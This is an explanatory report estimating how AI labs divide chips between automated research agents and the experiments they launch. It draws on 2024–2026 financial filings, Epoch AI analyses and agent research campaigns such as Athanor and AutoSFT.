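# How AI Labs Divide Compute Between Automated Researchers and Their Experiments

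## Why do AI researchers and their experiments compete for the same chips?

AI companies train and run their models on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The work these chips do is called compute, and it is measured in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or money. Until recently, research used compute only to run experiments, and human researchers came up with the ideas. Labs now also have automated researchers, AI agents that propose ideas, write code, launch experiments and read the results. Each agent is a language model working in a loop with software tools, and every step it takes is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Inference needs the same kind of chip as the experiments, so a lab that wants more automated researchers must take chips from some other use or pay for new ones.

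### One research cycle

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and told them only to raise the test scores of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as far as possible. About ten hours in, one copy, Agent 3, went through the answers from its first trained version of the small model. Many repeated the same text until they hit the length limit. On the logic puzzles, 238 of the 292 cut-off answers were loops.

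Agent 3 first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training shifts the model toward the better ones. This didn't remove the loops. Loops were rare in the practice answers because the model picked each next word partly at random, but they were common in most of the tests, where it always picked the likeliest word. Agent 3 stopped the run, wrote code to produce a quarter of the practice answers the way the tests did, and restarted training on a rebuilt set of problems. After 20 training steps, loops on a small validation set had fallen from 86 to 18. After 40, the model scored 57.3 on a full evaluation, up from 49.7, though the new problems may explain part of the gain. The other three agents copied the change within hours.

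The automated researcher used researcher inference, the compute that runs it, to read the answers, work out the cause and write the code. The abandoned training run, the restarted one and the evaluations used experiment compute, which covers whatever tests a research idea. Experiments run far longer than the agents' own work. A turn of agent work took four seconds at the median, a reinforcement-learning job 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes. Over the 104-hour campaign, the agents' sessions spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs, and they used no tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge for inference, while they waited. The agents' inference cost $1,074 at list prices, out of a total of roughly $11,800, and GPU time made up the rest.

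In that campaign, the experiments ran on the team's GPU nodes, while the agents' inference ran on whatever machines serve Claude and was billed per token. But when a company does research with its own model, the agents and their experiments use the same stock of chips.

### What else the chips do

Labs also use the same chips for serving, which is inference performed for customers through a chat product or a programming interface. Data generation is inference whose output becomes training material. A final training run produces a model that the lab releases or uses. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes it as the last step in a long exploration, which also includes trial runs at various scales and whole models that are never released. Research compute consists of researcher inference, experiments, data generation and final training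 runs, and excludes serving and idle chips.

### Counting chips

The basic unit is the chip-hour, one chip held for one hour. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes an agent that improves an industrial recommendation system. Each test of an idea took 64 GPUs, and the median test lasted 3.54 hours. That time includes some queueing, so the median test used a little less than 227 chip-hours.

Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of a fleet's computing power. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) expresses fleets in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This conversion covers only peak arithmetic, but memory bandwidth usually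 limits how fast a model generates text, because the chip must keep reloading the model's weights, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore support quite different numbers of automated researchers.

No real job reaches a chip's peak, either. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a job achieves, and it links operations to money. Denain and Wu use this formula:

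cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

One estimate for Nvidia's H800 uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. It assumes 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) and a lower range for reinforcement learning. Suppose a trial run needs 10²¹ operations. At 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, it takes about 940 chip-hours and costs about $1,900. At 10% utilisation, the same run takes about 2,800 chip-hours and costs about $5,600, and the chips are unavailable for other work for three times as long.

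People also use "utilisation" more loosely, for the share of time in which a chip is busy. In Zhou and colleagues' campaign, jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, but the GPUs were recorded as computing for only about 75%. A busy chip may also be doing work that nobody needs. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of nine optimizers (algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training) a lab should adopt. The agent worked on simulated GPUs that replayed recorded training runs. It trained every candidate to the end, kept the GPUs busy 93% of the time, and had the right answer after 19 hours. A careful engineer would have finished in four, because half an hour of training was enough to show that eight of the nine candidates could not pass. A reserved GPU costs the same whether it is idle, doing useful work or doing unneeded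 work, so chip-hours are a better measure than operations of what one use of the chips takes away from another.

### Opportunity cost and the binding constraint

Research groups were short of chips long before agents joined them. At the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), about 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs and request two to three times as many as the institute has, according to PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of the institute's own account. OpenAI's president told Kim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that every team there has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have, and that the company's most intense internal conversations are about how to allocate it. When chips are this scarce, the rental price understates a chip's opportunity cost, which is the value of the best use the lab gives up.

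In a hypothetical example, a lab has 100 chips for research. One chip running agents can prepare nine experiments a day, and each experiment uses one chip for a day.

| Chips for agents | Chips for experiments | Experiments prepared per day | Experiments completed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 180 | 80 |

When five of the lab's 100 chips run agents, 50 of the other 95 sit idle because the agents can't prepare enough experiments to fill them. Researchers are then the binding constraint, the input whose increase would speed up progress most, and moving one more chip to the agents adds nine completed experiments a day. When 20 chips run agents, prepared experiments pile up and experiment compute becomes the binding constraint. Each agent chip beyond ten then reduces completed experiments by one a day. With ten chips on agents and 90 on experiments,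 the agents prepare just enough experiments to fill the 90 chips, so moving a chip in either direction reduces the number completed.

The example is stricter than real research because it doesn't let either input replace the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Two inputs mostly have to be used together when σ is below 1 and can mostly replace each other when it is above 1. In the example, σ is zero. In real research, an agent that spends more inference on planning can sometimes get by with fewer experiments. The optimizer question that Pakhomov and colleagues set offered 70.6 GPU-hours of training runs, of which a careful plan needed 15.4.

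### Wages and chips

A human researcher also needs chips for experiments, but not for thinking, which the lab pays for in wages. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured both kinds of researcher's costs in dollars when it compared people with agents at speeding up the training of a small language model. It counted human labour at $150 an hour and added the cost of tokens and experiments. At $2 a chip-hour, one hour of that labour costs as much as 75 chip-hours.

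The exchange rate holds only while the lab can turn money into chips. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips, according to Epoch AI, so over a year or two they could in principle spend less on payroll and rent more chips. Over a few weeks, the number of chips is fixed, so adding an automated researcher takes chips away from other work, while adding an employee does not. A lab also pays employees while they wait for a training run to finish, whereas the agents in Zhou and colleagues' campaign incurred no token costs while they waited.

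Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds the distinction into a model of AI research with two fixed stocks, human researchers and the compute that runs automated ones. On a task that AI can perform, output is

ℓ + νz

where ℓ is the human labour on the task, z the compute on it, and ν the inference efficiency: the amount of research labour of a given quality that one unit of compute supplies. On any other task output is ℓ alone, however many chips the lab owns. (In the 100-chip example, ν corresponds to the nine experiments that one chip can prepare in a day.) If ν doubles, the same chips supply twice the labour, much as if the lab had doubled its automated staff. Tadepalli deliberately leaves experiment compute out of the model, along with the question of how a lab should divide its chips between the two.

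### Where the categories blur

Agents use inference, and their experiments use both inference and training. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference because the model changes with every update and must then write new answers, as the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In the two main training runs of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that built Cantonese-language models, writing answers took 81% and 87% of a typical step's time. Evaluating models and producing synthetic training data also use inference. Of every 100 GPU-hours available to Zhou and colleagues' agents, 22 went to evaluation and 17 to sampling answers, nearly all for new training data. The experiments therefore used 39 of every 100 GPU-hours for inference, not counting the answers written during reinforcement learning.

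Agents complicate this further, because a job that an agent launches may start other agents, which launch their own jobs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who want labs to publish how they use their compute, propose a log that could trace these launches. Each research job would carry pointers to the agent that started it and to every job and agent it starts. However, their category of internal inference combines evaluations, coding agents and the answers written during reinforcement learning, which suits public disclosure but hides the split between researchers and experiments.

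Sorting chip use by purpose, regardless of who launched each job, separates the AI researcher's share from the rest. If a person took over the agent's work and ordered exactly the same tests, the chip use that would disappear is researcher inference. The chip use that would remain belongs to the experiment, the dataset or the final training run.

| Workload | Counts as |
|---|---|
| A coding agent writes research code for a human or for another agent | Researcher inference |
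| A research agent starts helper agents to read results | Researcher inference |
| A lab runs a new agent on a benchmark to see how good it is | Experiment |
| A model writes practice answers during a trial of reinforcement learning | Experiment |
| A model writes practice answers during the run that yields the released version | Final training run |
| A model writes synthetic data to test a recipe | Experiment |
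| A model writes synthetic data in bulk for a release | Data generation |
| A job holds a chip that is waiting for other chips | Same as the job |
| No job holds the chip | Idle |

Published figures don't always separate the cost of an automated researcher from the cost of its experiments. *AutoSFT* (2026) describes an agent that designs training data, has a model write it, trains on it and evaluates the result. A run of 20 rounds used about $1,900 of tokens and roughly 130 GPU-hours of training and evaluation, which would cost about $450 at the $3.49 per GPU-hour that Zhou and colleagues used. The $1,900 covers both the agent and the model that writes the training data, and *AutoSFT* gives only the total. Writing the data is part of the experiments, so the automated researcher cost at most about $1,900 and possibly far less. Counting all the tokens as the researcher's would make it look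 four times as expensive as its experiments, the reverse of the *Athanor* campaign.

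## How do AI labs divide their compute today?

No leading lab publishes a full breakdown of how it uses its chips. Outsiders infer this from leaked investor documents, stock-exchange filings and estimates of what known training runs cost. Company accounts mostly record compute as either a cost of serving customers or a cost of research and development (R&D). The R&D category roughly matches research compute, but it can also include idle chips.

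### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on R&D and about $2 billion on inference for users. Only about $500 million of the R&D money went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

The totals come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which journalists saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had amortised the research cost, spreading it over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only the part charged to 2024. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and therefore counted $2 billion of research compute. It then added training and research together, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the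 company separates the two.

The guess that OpenAI spread the cost over two years affects the split, but not enough to change the overall conclusion. It puts serving at 26% of the total. If OpenAI hadn't spread the cost at all, R&D compute would come to $4 billion and serving to 31%. With a four-year schedule, R&D would come to $7 billion and serving to 20%. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year, but a compute bill of this size fits with the revenue of about $3.7 billion and the large loss that journalists also reported.

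Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs itself. It counted the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price of a chip-hour ($1.50 to $3). Using the geometric mean of each range gives about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million. Most of the $500 million estimate therefore depends on one model and on a cluster size that Epoch AI inferred partly from satellite images.

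For the other models, Epoch AI started from the number of arithmetic operations. It estimates that GPT-4o, for example, took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. At 30% utilisation and $2 a chip-hour, the middle of that range costs a little over $40 million. These numbers are rough, but even if the final runs had cost twice as much as Epoch AI thinks, they would have taken only a fifth of R&D compute.

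### The share of final training runs elsewhere

OpenAI could have been an exception, so Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

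The R&D totals for these companies are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from the companies' own prospectuses. The cost of the final runs is still an estimate. To calculate it, Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later and converted the operations used to train each model into dollars. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible prices and utilisation rates.

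MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family the share drops to 12.2%, which is a little too low because the R&D total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Denain and Wu treat the $141 million as twelve months of spending, but a separate Epoch AI breakdown of company expenses gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. If the nine-month label is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year and its final runs took a smaller share. Z.ai's total leaves out machines the company owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3% too.

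Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend less on exploration, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Because the data cover three companies and have wide error bars, the finding that final runs get a small share of compute is much safer than any explanation of why the companies differ.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains part of the reason final training runs take a small share of R&D compute. In late 2024, researchers found better methods of post-training, the stage that follows pre-training, and these produced models that reason at length before they answer. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million and $2 million. However, making the new methods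 work took many experiments. GPT-5's final run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the share that went to final runs probably fell that year. Epoch AI expected final runs to grow again with GPT-6.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025. R&D and inference each took roughly half, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) derive the inference figure from OpenAI's revenue of about $13.1 billion and its reported gross margin of 33%, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running the models. The other 67% gives about $8.8 billion for inference, or 54% of the compute bill. That leaves $7.5 billion for R&D,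 less than the $9 billion projected earlier. Free ChatGPT users accounted for between 40 and 50% of the inference compute.

Epoch AI used the same gross-margin method for Anthropic. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, and Epoch AI treats this as all of Anthropic's R&D compute spending. Revenue of $4.5 billion at a 40% gross margin implies $2.7 billion for inference, or about 40% of total compute spending. This assumes that all direct costs were for compute, but they can also include things like customer support, so $2.7 billion may be a little high. The training and inference figures add up to $6.8 billion, exactly what Anthropic reportedly paid for cloud compute that year. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because The Information is the source for both sides of the comparison.

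The two companies' serving shares aren't quite comparable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Anthropic pays for the chips when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, while OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. Microsoft's inference may have used up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that much would raise OpenAI's serving share from about half to 60%. Inference sold through Amazon and Google is roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute, and excluding it would lower Anthropic's serving share from 40% to about a third.

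The explorer also estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI derived this from the 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity that OpenAI disclosed. A second calculation, based on the $16.3 billion bill, gave 1.64 million, which lends some support to the bill figure. If half of the 1.74 million went to R&D, OpenAI had close to 900,000 H100-equivalents for that work.

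Anthropic's fleet was about 1.19 million, two-thirds the size of OpenAI's, although Anthropic spent 42% as much. Perhaps its capacity arrived late in the year, its Amazon and Google chips were cheaper, or the two sets of figures follow different accounting rules. The estimate of Anthropic's power capacity also comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, a competitor, so it may be biased.

At Google and Meta, it's hard to tell even how much compute the AI lab gets, because cloud customers and advertising systems also use the company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind gets about 46% of Google's working AI fleet, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 32 to 67%. Google's finance chief has said that the cloud business takes about half of the company's AI compute, but some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI estimates that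 Meta Superintelligence Labs gets 52% of Meta's fleet, with a range of 33 to 81%, but calls this estimate "vibe-sy". It also made a rough check of DeepMind's research compute using the $16.76 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent, spent in 2025 on an expense category that consists mainly of shared AI research. If half of that went to compute, DeepMind would have had over a million H100-equivalents for R&D alone, which Epoch AI thinks may be too many.

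### Anthropic's filings of autumn 2026

Better evidence came in October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent that amount in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. Most of it went to R&D and, by estimate, less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic therefore spent less than $3 billion on serving and more than $4.4 billion on R&D. Its R&D spending in those six months already exceeded the $4.1 billion reported for all of 2025.

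A week later Anthropic amended the filing to add unaudited third-quarter results. Revenue was $16.956 billion, and $5.0 billion of the quarter's costs came from compute rented under short-term commitments, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts compute costs at 58% of revenue, or about $9.8 billion. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, likewise gives "nearly $10 billion", compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic therefore spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the previous two quarters combined. The third-quarter total includes both serving and research.

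The table separates what companies or journalists reported from what has to be calculated or assumed. Each share comes from dividing the figures beside it.

| Lab and period | Source | Measured or reported | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Epoch AI | $3bn training, $1.8bn inference, $1bn amortised research | $5bn R&D; about $500m for final runs; serving 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Epoch AI; Sevilla and colleagues | $16.3bn compute; 33% gross margin | $8.8bn inference; serving 54% |
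| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu | $142m R&D compute, $38m inference | Serving 21%; final runs 22.6% of R&D compute (period disputed) |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu | $183m R&D compute, $9m inference | Serving 5%; final runs 12.3% of R&D compute (July 2024 to June 2025) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Epoch AI | $4.1bn training; 40% gross margin on $4.5bn revenue | $2.7bn inference; serving 40% |
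| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | EconoTimes; Downing | $8.945bn compute and infrastructure, most of it for R&D | Serving under a third |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | Rijo; Dina | Revenue $16.956bn; compute 58% of revenue | $9.8bn compute in total |

### Serving against research since 2024

The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to serving customers rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025. Research compute also grew, by about half, while spending on inference grew almost fivefold. Sevilla and colleagues cite a higher 2024 figure for serving, $2.4 billion, which includes hosting as well as inference. Spending still rises from that figure, but less steeply. Epoch AI's split for OpenAI ends in 2025. OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total.

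Anthropic seems to have moved the other way, from using 40% of its compute for serving in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026, though the two shares come from different kinds of evidence.

The 2025 share comes from a gross margin and the 2026 share from Anthropic's filing. On these figures, serving cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 and at most 18 cents in early 2026. Cheaper inference and higher prices could explain some of the drop, but the 2025 margin may also have included costs other than compute. Anthropic's spending on R&D compute, which doesn't depend on that margin, ran at more than twice the 2025 rate in the first half of 2026.

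Revenue helps explain how a lab can expand compute for research and for customers at once. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute bill was twice its revenue, and a year later it was 55% of revenue. The evidence from these two labs doesn't support a rule that serving customers takes compute away from research, or the reverse.

### Shares of money and shares of operations

All these percentages are shares of spending. Shares of the operations performed would be different, because some jobs use their chips more fully than others. Denain and Wu point out that experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, while engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy for weeks. If final runs took 10% of R&D spending and got twice as many operations out of each chip-hour as everything else, they would perform 18% of the operations. At MiniMax's 22.6% of spending, the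 same assumption gives 37%.

The correction can also go the other way. Reinforcement learning uses chips less fully than ordinary training, so a final training run that includes a lot of it may not be especially efficient. Inference has the same low utilisation, so serving probably accounts for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

Price differences also distort the shares. Anthropic told investors that its short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts, and about half of its third-quarter bill was short-term. Research's share of the bill would overstate its share of the chips if the short-term compute went mostly to research, and understate it if that compute went mostly to customers.

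Chip-hours matter more than operations when different uses compete for compute, so spending is a better guide than operation counts wherever every chip-hour costs the same.

### Where researcher inference disappears

None of these accounts separates inference for automated researchers from experiments. Accountants sort costs by purpose, so when a lab's agent writes code and launches a trial run, both the agent's tokens and the trial count as R&D. Epoch AI could separate the final training runs only because the finished models are public, which lets outsiders estimate the cost of those runs and subtract it. The remainder includes experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models, idle time and whatever the lab's own agents consumed. Outsiders have no comparable way to count those agents' tokens.

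A lab's total R&D compute doesn't show how much goes to automated researchers and how much to their experiments. In 2024 this probably mattered little, since agents did little of the research. It matters more now. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A company in that position could be spending much of its R&D compute on automated researchers, or only a little if they need little compute to run. Estimates of the split have to draw on other evidence, such as Anthropic's snapshot for July 2026, or on the allocations that scenario writers assume.

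## How much compute do AI research agents already use?

The most detailed public figures on researcher inference come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, and usage at the 90th percentile was more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI valued this usage at API prices, the rates that outside developers pay per token. METR valued human labour at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At these rates, the median researcher's agents cost more than half as much as the researcher, and agents at the 90th percentile cost nearly six times as much.

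OpenAI also added up agent runtime, which came to 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every eight-hour workday of human labour. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, total agent runtime was lower than total human labour.

These figures cover most but not all of OpenAI's agent usage, so the true totals are somewhat higher. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An hour of agent runtime also isn't worth an hour of a researcher's time. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which covers OpenAI's November follow-up, reports that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

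OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by type of work. In January, the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, coding, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had all grown, while high-level planning still took a minimal share. So most of this inference supports research that people direct rather than agents that choose their own questions.

### The average behind the two percentiles

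Estimating the total takes a mean, and the two percentiles give only a lower limit for it. The top tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day each and the next four-tenths at least $600. If the bottom half used nothing, the mean is

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940 a day

The real mean must be higher, since this calculation caps the heaviest users at $7,000 each. How much higher depends on what those users actually spend. Data this uneven is often assumed to follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of spending follows a bell curve. A lognormal curve through OpenAI's two percentiles has a mean of about $3,800 a day, four times the minimum, with the top tenth of researchers accounting for nearly three-quarters of the spending. OpenAI's actual distribution may differ, but a few very heavy users could easily account for most of the bill.

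Dividing by 25 hours of runtime gives at least $38 per agent-hour, or about $150 with the lognormal mean. Other projects paid less. The four agents in Zhou and colleagues' *Athanor* campaign cost about $2.60 an hour each, or $20 for each hour in which they weren't waiting for a job. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes how Steinberger, who created the open-source agent framework OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, ran about 100 agents for a month. At API prices they cost $1.3 million, or about $18 an hour each if they ran continuously. Optimised usage would have cost about $300,000, or $4 an hour each.

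OpenAI's researchers may use more expensive models or faster settings, and they have less reason to economise than customers who pay list price. The gap would also be smaller if OpenAI's runtime total leaves out some of the helper agents that other agents start. Steinberger's bill shows that the cost of running the same number of agents can vary more than fourfold, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how much compute they use.

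### How fast usage is growing

*Research acceleration* (Willison, 2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending rose from about $50 in April to $150 in June and $600 in late August, a twelvefold increase in four or five months. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, uses breakpoint fits, which look for dates when the growth rate changed and estimate a separate trend on each side. The monthly doubling therefore describes only the most recent period.

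Token counts suggest that a switch to more expensive models isn't the main reason researchers' spending at API prices rose. In a separate study of its staff, OpenAI found that the median research user produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase over the same period was 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal.

Growth may have slowed a little since the summer. Udinmwen reported in November that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. If this is the same 90th percentile that was $7,000 in mid-August, it more than tripled in at most three months. Monthly doubling would have multiplied it by four in two months and by eight in three.

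Either rate far exceeds the growth in chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in capacity for agentic inference at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. A quantity that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. So OpenAI's agents must have been using a rising share of the company's chips, though that share may have started very small.

### From daily spending to a share of research compute

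Estimating a yearly total requires several assumptions beyond OpenAI's figures. If the research organisation has 1,000 people who each use agents at the minimum average of $940 a day for 250 working days a year, the total is $235 million at API prices.

The compute for the $235 million of usage costs OpenAI less than that. In 2025, OpenAI spent between $4.4 billion and $5.3 billion on inference for paying customers, or 34 to 40 cents per dollar of revenue. At 40 cents, the usage would cost OpenAI $94 million. That rate covers both subscriptions and API sales, so the cost per dollar of API sales alone could be quite different.

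OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to R&D, as about half of its compute spending did in 2025, the research budget is $25 billion, and researcher inference at the August rate takes 0.4% of it. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Yearly cost of researcher inference | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | $94m | 0.4% |
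| 500 people | $47m | 0.2% |
| 2,000 people | $188m | 0.8% |
| Mean of $3,800 a day (lognormal) | $380m | 1.5% |
| Usage on all 365 days | $137m | 0.5% |
| Compute costs 18 cents per API dollar | $42m | 0.2% |
| Compute costs the full API price | $235m | 0.9% |
| Research budget of $7.5bn, as in 2025 | $94m | 1.3% |
| Monitoring adds 20% | $113m | 0.5% |
| Usage doubles three more times | $752m | 3.0% |

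Anthropic spent at most 18 cents on serving per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. The monitoring row uses an OpenAI estimate, reported by Mink in the newsletter *The Rundown AI*, that checking what agents do adds roughly 20% to the inference being checked. Monitoring counts as researcher inference because it would disappear if people did the agents' work.

If OpenAI is short of chips for customers, the full API price is the right measure, because every token a researcher uses is one the company can't sell.

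The August share would be 11% with 2,000 people, the lognormal mean, usage every day of the year and the full API price. These four high-end assumptions are unlikely to all hold. But the $940 mean is certainly too low, so 1% or 2% is a more reasonable guess for August than 0.4%.

Growth soon matters more than any of these uncertainties. If usage kept doubling every month and the budget stayed at $25 billion, researcher inference would grow from 0.4% of the budget to all of it in eight months, or from 1.5% in six. A fourfold error in the August estimate therefore moves the date by only two months. The doubling has to slow well before then, because spending the whole budget on inference would leave no chips for experiments.

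If 40 cents of each API dollar goes to compute and a chip-hour costs $2, the median researcher's $600 a day pays for 120 chip-hours, or five chips running around the clock. At the 90th percentile, the spending pays for 58 chips. A thousand people at the minimum average would use about 7,800 chips on a working day, slightly under 1% of the roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI may have had for R&D at the end of 2025.

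### Tokens and experiments in single projects

OpenAI's figures cover the agents but not the experiments they launch, although the company reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Individual research projects sometimes publish figures for both. The ratio of agents' use to experiments' use is very different in the *Athanor* campaign and *AutoSFT*, the agent that designs training data.

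The list-price columns below use the prices the projects would pay as customers. The last column gives the estimated ratio for a lab that runs its own model on its own chips, assuming tokens cost 40% of list price and GPUs cost $2 an hour instead of $3.49.

| Project | Tokens at list price | GPU time | Tokens per $1 of GPU time | Same ratio at a lab's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Athanor* | $1,074 | about $10,700 | $0.10 | $0.07 |
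| *AutoSFT* | $1,900 | about $450 | $4.20 | $2.90 |

The *AutoSFT* ratios are upper limits because the $1,900 also paid for writing training data. If writing the data took three-quarters of the tokens, the agent itself would have cost about $475 and the experiments, including the data, about $1,875. That would be about 25 cents of researcher inference per dollar of experiments at list prices, not far from *Athanor*'s ratio.

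Much of the remaining difference comes from the size of the experiments. *AutoSFT* used about 6.5 GPU-hours per round, while *Athanor* used about 3,100 in total, estimated from its bill. An agent has to write code and read results however large the test is, so its share of the cost falls as tests get bigger. The industrial system described in *MLE Agents* used up to 227 chip-hours for a median test, or about $450 at $2 an hour. An active agent-hour cost $20 in *Athanor*. At that rate, an agent would have to work for more than 22 hours on a test that size before its tokens cost as much as the test.

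Frontier labs run some far larger experiments, which would push the ratio down further. But they also run many small ones, and their agents spend tokens on code and troubleshooting that never lead to a training run. The 1–2% estimated for OpenAI is lower than the roughly 7% in *Athanor*, but people at OpenAI still direct much of the work and do part of it. Their labour isn't counted as compute, so the agents' share could rise as they take over more of that work, even if the experiments stay the same size.

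### Anthropic's snapshot of July 2026

AI-driven R&D used about 12% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute between July 13 and 20, and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post that also covers how much AI R&D is done by AI and how well people oversee the agents.

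EconoTimes doesn't define "AI-driven". The 12% could cover the agents' own inference, the experiments they launch, or both, and each reading gives a very different estimate of researcher inference.

If the 12% is inference alone, Anthropic's agents were already using a large part of its research compute, and their experiments used more. Those experiments can't have been as expensive relative to the agents as in *Athanor*, where 7 cents went to tokens for every dollar of GPU time. At that ratio, the experiments would have needed about 170% of the company's research compute. Even if they had used all of the remaining 88%, they would have used only about seven times as much compute as the agents.

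If the 12% covers both researcher inference and experiments, researcher inference is 0.8% of research compute by the *Athanor* ratio and 9% by the *AutoSFT* upper limit. If the 12% covers only the experiments, researcher inference is additional, and by the *Athanor* ratio it is a little under 1% of research compute.

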